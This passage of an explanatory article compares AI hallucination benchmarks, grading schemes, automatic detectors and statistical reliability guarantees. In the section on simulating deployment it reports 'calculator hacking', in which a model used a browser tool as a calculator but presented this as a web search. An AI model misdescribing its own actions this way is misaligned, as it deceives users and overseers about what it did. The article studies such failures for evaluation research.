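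On version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79 per cent, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It must therefore have answered about 12 per cent wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 57 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4 per cent, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8 per cent. On an earlier version, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as the lowest, at 1 per cent. LFM3-1.7B and MiniCPM5-1B are tiny models that can store few facts, so their rates are probably low because they often abstain.

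Small differences in the rate also mean little. Artificial Analysis runs the 3,000 questions once, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If we treat them as a random sample of similar questions, Fable 5.2's accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. Its hallucination rate depends only on the 630 or so questions it did not get right, so the margin is larger, about 4 points.

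### Grading that rewards guessing

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns none, so guessing can never lower the expected score. Suppose Model B had guessed on the 49 questions it abstained from and got 5 of them right. Its accuracy would rise from 30 to 35 per cent, but its wrong answers would rise from 21 to 65. Jackson and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward this behaviour, and that training models to do well on these benchmarks reinforces overconfidence.

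A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs λ points, a guess earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when

p > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. A penalty of three points raises that threshold to 75 per cent, and a penalty of nine points raises it to 90 per cent. A model can follow such a rule only if it can estimate how likely it is to be right.

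The net score on AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Model A would score 80 − 18 = 62 and Model B 30 − 21 = 9. After its round of guessing, Model B would drop to 35 − 65 = −30. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, which gave them negative scores.

Under this penalty, a developer can make a model less cautious without lowering its net score, as long as the model gains one right answer for each additional wrong one. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2 per cent of the questions correctly, 1.8 points more than Fable 5. According to Artificial Analysis, its hallucination rate was also higher, at 72.6 per cent. This works out to about 1.8 points more wrong answers, and the two models' net scores were level. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had a net score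 7 points above that of Opus 4.8 and a hallucination rate 14 points higher, at 50 per cent. Whether Opus 5 is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

Fable 5 gave about three right answers for each wrong one, and GLM-5.2 gave about 1.2. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, someone who doesn't check the answers is better off with no answers than with either model's, at least on questions like these.

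Combining accuracy with the hallucination rate can penalise a model for knowing more. In its overall index of model intelligence, Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10 per cent and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5 per cent. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong and 9 abstentions, roughly the results of Fable 5.2, would contribute 0.10 × 79 + 0.05 × 42.9 = 10.04 points to the index. If it then answered one more question correctly instead of abstaining, its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, and its contribution would fall to 0.10 × 80 + 0.05 × 40 = 10.00. This happens only for models that already get most questions right. For GLM-5.2, the same change would raise the total.

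SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, also sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its summary score is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones, which simplifies to

F = 2 × right ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

Model A scores 160 ÷ 198 = 0.81 and Model B 60 ÷ 151 = 0.40. An extra guess with probability p of being right adds 2p to the top of the fraction on average and 1 to the bottom, so it raises the score F whenever p is greater than F/2. Model A therefore gains from guessing when its chance of being right is above about 40 per cent, and Model B when its chance is above about 20 per cent, so this score gives the weaker model an incentive to guess when it is less likely to be right.

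SimpleQA no longer separates the best models when they can search the web. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1 per cent for GPT-5-thinking with search, and an estimate that about 3 per cent of the benchmark's entries contain errors. Errors in the answer key could therefore account for much of the remaining 4.9 per cent.

### False, or only unsupported?

An answer key works for questions with one short answer. For longer texts, many evaluators use a source document instead. Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, publishes a leaderboard for which models summarize short documents. According to the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, Vectara's own evaluation model scores the summaries. The leaderboard measures whether a summary is faithful to the document, not whether it is true, so a summary that silently corrects a mistake in the document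 counts as a hallucination.

CodingFleet, a site that compares AI models, copied eleven of Vectara's rates in May 2026. They ran from 5.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini to 12.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, a much larger and more capable model. One possible reason for the higher rate is that a model with more knowledge adds more true statements that are not in the document.

Two of these models also appear among the AA-Omniscience rates that arrowtsx.dev quoted in June:

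| | Vectara | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.3% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.6% | 94% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro has the lower rate on one test and the higher rate on the other. The 0.7-point gap on Vectara's test may be chance. The tenfold difference between the columns comes mostly from how the two rates are measured, not from chance or the models. Vectara gives models the facts to summarize and reports the share of all summaries that contain unsupported claims. Artificial Analysis has models answer from memory and calculates the rate only over the questions they didn't get right. Vectara has also replaced its original test documents because the leading models' scores had bunched together at the top.

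### Counting claims and citations

A long reply can contain dozens of claims, so evaluators also have to choose a unit. If each of 20 claims has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the rate per claim is 5 per cent, but the chance that the reply contains at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The rate per claim suits a reader who wants one fact from the reply, while someone who plans to publish the whole reply needs to know the chance that it contains any error.

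Counting by claim became common after FActScore, a 2023 method that splits a text into short "atomic" facts and reports the share that a knowledge source such as Wikipedia supports. Used alone, this share favours caution, because a biography of one supported sentence gets a perfect score. Fan and colleagues note that such benchmarks therefore usually also report recall, which is how much of the relevant information the text includes.

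HalluHard, the benchmark of Fan and colleagues, has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and each question comes with an instruction to cite sources. The researchers sample five claims from each reply outside programming, or all of them if there are fewer than five, so a long reply counts no more than a medium one. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then searches for the cited source, reads it where possible and decides whether it supports the claim. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators about the content 87.9 per cent of the time.

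A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support it. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, but it requires questions whose answers do not change over time. For programming, the judge looks for packages, functions and installation commands that do not exist, and marks the whole reply as a hallucination if it finds one. These are some of the results from February 2026, in per cent:

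| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, web search | GLM-4.7-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 | 67.7 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 | 90.7 |
| Medical | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 | 59.2 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 | 77.1 |

Many of the statements about research counted in Opus 4.5's 84.0 per cent may have been true but missing from the paper that the model cited, so the figure doesn't measure how many were false. The average is also hard to interpret, because it combines rates per claim in three fields with a rate per reply in the fourth.

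For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately whether the cited sources exist and whether they support the claims. Without web search, 38.6 per cent of Opus 4.5's claims failed the reference check and 83.9 per cent had unsupported content. With web search, the figures fell to 7.0 and 29.5 per cent. A university that checked only whether the cited works existed would find a problem in about one in 14 of the claims made with web search, and would miss most of the claims that the works do not support.

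Replies without checkable claims add nothing to the numerator or denominator of HalluHard's rate, so HalluHard doesn't reward abstaining as AA-Omniscience does. Fan and colleagues also found in a separate experiment that models abstain less in long replies than on short questions. GLM-5.2's low rate on AA-Omniscience therefore gives little reason to expect a low rate on HalluHard. GLM-4.7, an earlier model from the same company, had the fourth-highest average hallucination rate of the 17 configurations the researchers tested, well above that of Claude Opus 4.5.

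The table below sets out the choices behind each benchmark.

| Benchmark | What counts as a hallucination | Unit | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | An answer that contradicts the key | Question not answered correctly | In the denominator |
| SimpleQA | An answer that contradicts the key | Question | A separate category |
| Vectara | A summary that the document does not support | Summary | Outside the rate |
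| FActScore | A fact that the knowledge source does not support | Claim | Outside the rate |
| HalluHard | A missing or unsupportive source, or code that refers to something that does not exist | Claim, or reply for programming | No claims to count |

### Asking the same question again

Most published rates come from one attempt at each question, or from an average over attempts. Neither shows whether a model that answers a question correctly today will do so again tomorrow. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, set out to measure this in 2026. According to its *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, it asks leading chatbots the same questions every day and judges the answers on consistency as well as accuracy.

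Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the first ten weeks. Staff checked by hand the chatbots' repeated replies to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many replies were accurate, and no model repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But in a few cases a chatbot's replies were clearly inconsistent, and one chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

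Some of the other faults the charity found would be easy to miss in a count of false claims. Several chatbots gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Each sentence in such a reply may match an official source, even though the reply doesn't say where the rules apply. Chatbots also presented old figures as current, and a judge with an equally old answer key would have marked those figures correct.

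How often a model is right every time, rather than just once, depends on how its errors are spread. If a model has an accuracy of 97 per cent and always fails on the same 3 per cent of questions, it will answer the other 97 per cent correctly however often they are repeated. If instead it has an independent 3 per cent chance of failing on each try, it will be right five times in a row on only 0.97⁵, or 86 per cent, of questions. Both models have the same error rate on a single try, but only the first fails on particular questions that a user could learn to avoid. Rewording a question can also cause failures, since a model may handle one wording reliably and another badly.

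### Severity and the user's own questions

Most of these rates give every error the same weight, so a wrong middle name in a biography counts as much as a wrong dose in a treatment plan. A hospital comparing two systems would need to know how many errors of each kind they make, because the system with fewer errors may make the more dangerous ones.

Some evaluators include severity in the definition of a hallucination. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, define a medical hallucination as output that is wrong, illogical or unsupported "in ways that could alter clinical decisions". They report that the median share of replies without hallucinations was 76.6 per cent for general-purpose models and 51.3 per cent for medical models. In a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, a document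 gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Under both rules, somebody has to decide which errors matter, and experts may disagree.

The mix of questions can affect a hallucination rate more than the choice of model. Fan and colleagues cite a rate of around 1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, without web browsing, on LongFact, a set of requests for long answers on well-documented subjects. On HalluHard, GPT-5-thinking had a rate of 64.8 per cent. HalluHard's questions cover more obscure material, and its grading requires a supporting source for each claim.

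A hallucination rate also depends on the type of obscure question. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but little-known ones. The models abstained more often when the item was invented and made up answers more often when it was real. A test that used only invented items would therefore make the models look more careful than they are with real, little-known ones.

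Test designers also choose hard questions on purpose, since easy ones do not separate the models. When Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience, most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed. The rate for a particular group of users is a weighted average:

user's rate = Σ (share of questions of type i) × (rate on type i)

A published average weights each field by its share of the benchmark. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 has a lower average hallucination rate on HalluHard than GPT-5.2-thinking, 30.2 per cent against 38.2 per cent. But a programmer would do better with GPT-5.2-thinking, whose rate on programming is 15.8 per cent against 29.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. On medical guidelines, Opus 4.5 is ahead, with 29.2 per cent against 48.8 per cent. If an organization's requests don't resemble any of the benchmark's four fields,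 none of these figures is a good estimate for it, and it will have to mark the answers to a sample of its own users' questions.

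## Do automatic hallucination detectors detect false statements?

Checking answers by hand is slow, so developers often use a detector, a program that scores how likely an output is to be a hallucination. Detectors assess truth indirectly, by measuring a property that often goes with it, such as support in a document or agreement among several answers. A detector therefore misses false statements that have the property it measures.

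Researchers usually report a detector's quality as its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bad answer a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Random scores have an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has 1. The AUROC also depends on who or what labeled the answers good or bad.

### Support in a source

An entailment detector splits an output into claims, uses an entailment model to compare each claim with the closest passages of a source document, and flags the claims that the passages do not support. Like any faithfulness check, it misses errors copied from the source.

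Automatic hallucination detectors work best when the output stays close to the source's wording. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) built a detector from a small entailment model that links each claim to its evidence. On answers written from source passages, it found 92.7 per cent of the errors marked by human annotators. A language model given the same source found 91.5 per cent and raised more false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase more, the entailment detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.52. This measure averages the share of errors flagged and the share of correct items not flagged, so 0.52 is hardly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

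### Agreement among repeated samples

Other detectors need no source. They ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, because a model that lacks the relevant information tends to give different answers. The best-known such measure is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

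The program first samples several answers, ten in most of their experiments. It then groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other in the context of the question. Finally, it calculates the entropy of the groups, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose a model gives five answers to "When did the bridge open?": "1932", "In 1932", "It opened in 1932", "1923" and "1930". All five texts differ, so the entropy of the wording is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. By meaning, there are three groups with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The semantic entropy is therefore 0.44 + 0.46 + 0.46, or about 1.37 bits. (A fuller version also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers.)

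If the bridge opened in 1932, other sets of five answers would score as follows:

| Five sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 five times | 0 bits | 5 |
| 1932 three times, 1923, 1930 | 1.37 bits | 3 |
| Five different years | 2.32 bits | At most 1 |
| 1923 five times | 0 bits | 0 |

The last row gets the same perfect score as the first, so a detector that measures only agreement cannot distinguish them, however many answers it samples.

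Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for predicting wrong answers, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. The grouping can also separate answers that should be together. When a model answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the program treated these answers as having different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

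### Errors that a model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. How much this matters depends on how common such errors are. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) counted them for four small open models on three sets of factual questions. They sampled three answers to each question and, when all three were wrong, classed the error as repeated if at least two matched. One model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, although he plays football.

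Repeated errors made up 59 to 77 per cent of the total for three of the models and 16 to 30 per cent for the fourth. Disagreement among the answers separated varying errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. For repeated errors, the AUROC was only 0.34 to 0.55.

Part of this gap follows from the method, because the researchers used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. They therefore kept the sorting fixed and tried detecting errors with two other measures of how much the full replies varied. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. A developer also cannot rely on a single list of questions that cause repeated errors, because these differ between models. Of the 347 questions that two of the models both failed, 181 produced repeated errors in the first model but varied errors in the second.

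Taking more samples does not solve the problem. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68 per cent of one class of confident errors persisted across ten samples. Among answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.54 for one model and 0.52 for another, where 0.5 is chance.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested whether common detectors respond to correctness or to consistency. They ran four detectors on multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks, using 16 older models, and varied the prompts, for example by shuffling the options, to see which answers were stable. The detectors' average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 tests, but between right and wrong answers in only 6. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions,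 none of the four detectors separated right answers from wrong ones. Because the comparison uses averages, it may understate what the detectors can do with individual answers.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) concludes that the most direct test for an error a model has learned as fact is comparison with outside evidence.

### Signals from inside the network

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal states. For each token, it takes the list of numbers h at some layer of the network and calculates

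p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training sets w and b so that p is high for tokens that belong to hallucinations. A probe needs labelled examples but no repeated sampling, and it can run while the model is still writing.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find made-up names, dates and citations in long answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label each item by checking it on the web. The table gives their results for Llama-3.3-70B, with the better of two types of probe. The training data included no questions from HealthBench or MATH.

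| Test | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of probe | Hallucinations caught by the probe at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.79 | 0.88 | 65% |

This is good evidence that a probe can work on long answers and outside the subjects it was built for. But the labels came from Claude's checks, which are also fallible. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged items. The probes are designed to detect invented items, so they may miss a false relation between real ones, such as a real discovery credited to the wrong real scientist.

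Internal signals can reveal some repeated errors. In *The Alignment Paradox*, the spread of the model's final token probabilities detected errors with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73 among the confident answers for which agreement was useless. Darshan and colleagues detected repeated errors with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.79, using signals recorded while the model formed a single answer, though varying errors were still easier to detect.

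It is often unclear what these signals respond to. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) studied three statistics that need no training. The hidden score is (1/m) log det(HHᵀ), where H has one row of internal numbers for each of m tokens. It is the logarithm of a volume and is large when the rows are long and point in different directions. Matrix entropy also measures how spread out the rows are, and the attention score measures how strongly the network weights each token when processing that same token.

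The researchers wrote questions with numerical answers about multiplication, historical dates and counting words. They put each correct answer into a fixed sentence and then corrupted it in one of five ways. They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's internal states as it processed these ready-made replies. The table gives the AUROC for the most severe version of each change, with all three subjects combined.

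| Change to the correct reply | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Hesitant wording, such as "maybe" | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Reply to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Contradictory repetitions | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Reply cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The statistics were good at detecting irrelevant replies but poor at detecting false ones. An AUROC of 0.03 means the hidden score nearly always ranked a self-contradictory reply as better than a correct one. A developer who tested such a detector on a mixture of these faults could get a respectable average even though it hardly responds to false statements.

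Wrong numbers were easier to find within a single subject. The best AUROC was 0.92 for multiplication, 0.75 for dates and 0.65 for counting. When the subjects were combined, the differences between subjects obscured the difference between right and wrong answers. Yeats and colleagues largely removed this effect by comparing each reply with copies in which they had changed the number by 1, 2 or 5, up or down. This raised the AUROC for the smallest errors from about 0.55 to between 0.89 and 0.96. The correction requires a program to find the answer within the reply and generate plausible alternatives, which is easy for a number but harder for a medical explanation. A wrong date that the model had learned as fact might also stand out from the altered dates, as a correct one does.

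Trained probes also do worse on new material. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a probe direction learned from prepared pairs of good and bad answers had an AUROC of 0.94 on such pairs but 0.48 on text the model generated itself. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that, across six subjects and five small models, detectors trained on one subject consistently did worse on the others. Obeso and colleagues trained on a much wider range of prompts, which may be why their probes transferred better. But their probes lost about 0.10 of AUROC on long answers when trained only on short ones.

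### A language model as judge

Developers can also ask a language model to judge whether an answer is correct. Without a source, the judge can rely only on its training and the plausibility of the text. Kumar and colleagues describe a system that retrieved three passages about home extensions and then told a user that they did not give the cost of adding a second floor, although one passage did give a price range. A judge that received only the answer did not flag it in any of three attempts. The same judge flagged it when the researchers added the passages to the prompt.

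The comparison was repeated on a benchmark of claims with source documents, using three judges whose prices differed by a factor of at least ten. Giving the judges the source raised balanced accuracy from 0.57–0.59 to 0.78–0.80, a far larger difference than the one between judges.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) points out that a judge without references may lack knowledge of recent events and rare subjects, and so be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible invention. A judge may also have learned the same false claim as the model it checks, just as the models in consensus sampling can share an error. The two small judges in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) accepted few false claims but rejected many true ones, and their decisions largely followed what they had already learned. Larger judges know more and may reject fewer true claims.

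Recent judge models do well when they can check claims against a source. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with a human annotator on 90 to 95 per cent of 101 claims. Gemini flagged all 46 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 5 of the 55 supported ones. A second annotator, working on different claims, was more lenient than GPT-5.2 and accepted 12 that it had flagged as unsupported. In *DocScope* (2026), a test on long documents, agreement with human labels was 0.79 for GPT-5.5, 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.88 for Qwen3.6-Plus, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both papers tested whether judges can tell if a claim is faithful to a source, and a judge that is good at this may still be poor at checking facts from memory.

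A poor judge can also make a system's answers worse if the system acts on its feedback. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers to tasks with strict instructions, using feedback from a judge that was not given the instructions. The share of instructions the model followed fell from 84 to 70 per cent. When they told the model to revise without feedback, the share rose to 87 per cent.

### Do detectors agree with people, or with one another?

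Different kinds of detector should mostly flag the same answers if they all measure falsehood. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using six sets of metrics that ranged from word overlap to a GPT-4 judge. The tests covered four datasets, 37 models with up to 70 billion parameters, and five decoding methods (rules for choosing the next token).

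Only the GPT-4 judge agreed with human labels fairly consistently. It scored 0.66 to 0.84 on five labelled sets, where random labels would score 0.50 to 0.56. Critic, an entailment classifier trained on dialogue, scored 0.74 to 0.83 on three sets of dialogue but 0.49 and 0.53 on the two sets from HaluEval. A metric designed to measure factual consistency was no better than chance on average.

Correlations between the metrics were mostly weak. On two of the dialogue sets, two metrics were both correct more than 80 per cent of the time, but only because both flagged every reply and most of the replies were hallucinations. The metrics also scored abstention differently. Some of Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them poor scores for similarity to the source but good ones from Critic and GPT-4.

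GPT-4 and most of the other models in this study are now old. The newer results suggest that judges now agree with people more often, at least when they have the source. They do not show that the simpler metrics have become more reliable.

### Tests that flatter detectors

A detector's score can also be too high because the test is faulty. Many researchers have used ROUGE, the word-overlap score, to decide which answers count as wrong. Janiak and colleagues re-evaluated several detectors using GPT-4o-mini to judge correctness instead. In the most extreme case, for one model on one dataset, the AUROC of a detector based on token probabilities fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a drop of 31 per cent, although the paper reports 45.9 per cent because it divides the difference by the lower figure. With the other model they tested, the same detector's average AUROC over three datasets hardly changed.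 Semantic entropy was among the more stable methods. Its average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for one model and rose slightly for the other.

The new grades are not perfect either. On 200 answers, GPT-4o-mini's grades matched human judgments much better than ROUGE's did, but the sample was chosen to include many cases in which the two methods disagreed, so it can't be used to estimate how often either is right on ordinary answers.

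Wrong answers tended to be longer, so Janiak and colleagues then tried to detect them from length alone. For the Mistral model, the average length of several sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for Eigenscore, a more complex method that uses internal states. Eigenscore was also strongly correlated with length, so it may succeed largely by detecting long answers. For the Llama model, average length was less competitive, at 0.72 against 0.77 for semantic entropy and 0.75 for Eigenscore. If a detector does no better than answer length, its score gives little reason to think that it responds to falsehood.

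Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found another fault in a comparison of 22 detectors. In the versions of four datasets that they examined, the prompt contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. On one of these, HaluEval, a method that compared the answers' wording without access to the model reached an AUROC of 0.98. When the researchers had the model write its own answers, their probe's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

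On RAGTruth, a set of freely written answers that people had labelled, most of the 22 methods were close to chance, perhaps because Hussain and Kantarcioglu had only about 400 RAGTruth examples for training. *Grounding Probes* (2026) shows that errors in this dataset can be detected. Its probes, which read the internal states of a second model, had an AUROC of 0.86 averaged over types of task. Pooling all the tasks raises this to 0.89, because some tasks produce more hallucinations than others and a probe can score higher just by recognising the type of task.

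### When false claims are rare

Test sets often contain about as many bad answers as good ones. In ordinary use, false claims may be much rarer, so a larger share of the claims a detector flags would be true. Suppose 2 per cent of 10,000 claims are false, and a detector flags 90 per cent of the false claims (its sensitivity) and leaves 90 per cent of the true ones unflagged (its specificity). It would flag 180 false claims and 980 true ones, so only about 16 per cent of the flagged claims would be false.

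| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flags are correct, or about 16 per cent. If half of the claims were false, 90 per cent of the flags would be correct, with exactly the same detector. In general,

share of correct flags = (sensitivity × f) ÷ [sensitivity × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f)]

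where f is the share of claims that are false. Improving sensitivity hardly helps when f is small. A judge that missed nothing and wrongly flagged 5 claims in 55, as Gemini did in the comparison above, would still be right in only 18 per cent of its flags at this rate.

False alarms are more likely in long answers. If the detector's mistakes were independent, an answer with 20 true claims would get at least one flag 88 per cent of the time. A system that blocked every flagged answer would block most good answers of that length. Obeso and colleagues had a similar problem when they made a model abstain whenever their probe's score was too high. To reduce hallucinations meaningfully, they had to lose about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical.

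The same detector can still be useful to a person who checks claims. Someone with time to check 500 of the 10,000 claims would find about 10 false ones by picking at random, and about 78 by picking from the flagged claims. Starting with the highest scores would probably find more. Only 0.23 per cent of the unflagged claims are false, compared with about 2 per cent of all claims. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.7 can improve the order in which people review outputs.

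The 0.23 per cent figure depends on the detector catching 90 per cent of the false claims in this collection. If the detector works by checking agreement among the model's sampled answers, and most of the errors are ones the model repeats, it will catch far fewer, and the reviewer will rarely see the errors it misses. Checking a random sample of the unflagged claims against outside sources would give an estimate of how many it misses.

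## What can calibration and repeated sampling guarantee?

A developer can run a model many times, count the failures and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. The developer can also calibrate a filter on labelled examples so that wrong answers get through no more than a chosen share of the time. Both methods give guarantees without any knowledge of how the model works, but only if the test cases resemble those the model will handle in use and are labelled correctly.

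### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in N trials is then (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is above about 3/N, this chance is below 5 per cent, because e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. After N trials without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that

p < 3/N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is the one-sided version of the Clopper-Pearson limit. The light-bulb example used the two-sided version, which gives 3.7/N at 95 per cent confidence.

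To certify a failure rate below one in a million, the developer needs about three million trials without a single failure. If some trials fail, the Clopper-Pearson method finds the highest rate at which so few failures would still have a 5 per cent chance, and the required number of trials goes up:

| Failures seen | Upper limit on the rate | Trials needed to certify one in a million |
|---|---|---|
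| 0 | 3.0/N | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/N | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/N | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/N | 10.5 million |

A model that meets the target can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is one in two million, there is a 78 per cent chance of at least one failure in three million trials.

Somebody also has to label the outputs. At one minute each, three million outputs would take 50,000 hours, so a program usually does the labelling. If it wrongly flags one safe output in 10,000, it will raise about 300 false alarms, and people will have to check them all. Any harmful output that the program misses isn't counted as a failure, so the limit applies only to failures the program can detect.

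Measuring a small failure rate takes even more trials than putting an upper limit on it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million runs. They tested three small models on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers could be changed, and found that failures cluster. In one type of problem about golf balls, 82 per cent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was two-sevenths. In one case, the model calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

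By testing more often where failures cluster and correcting for the uneven sampling, Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer runs for the same precision. But a developer has to see some failures first to learn where they cluster, so the method offers little help with a model that has not yet failed. The researchers left out combinations of model and problem type with too few failures.

Clustering also makes it risky to count repeated runs of the same prompts as separate trials. Suppose a model always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others. A developer who draws 1,000 prompts at random and runs each 1,000 times has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures in a million runs. The rule of three would then give an upper limit on the failure rate of three in a million, although the true rate is one in a thousand.

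### Trials from the right distribution

The prompts also have to come from the distribution that the guarantee covers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how closely a developer can approximate that distribution. They took real ChatGPT conversations with earlier OpenAI models, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to predict the rate after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates.

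OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A confidence interval could not have revealed this problem, because it accounts only for random sampling error, and sampling more conversations would have narrowed it around the wrong rate.

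For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better mainly when a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, making the more accurate prediction in 8 of 11 such cases. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

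The trials must also be independent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this assumption fails for long conversations and for agents, because memory and tools carry effects from one task to the next. An agent that saves a false note may repeat the error in later tasks, so a hundred tasks by that agent are not a hundred independent trials.

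### Deleting doubtful claims

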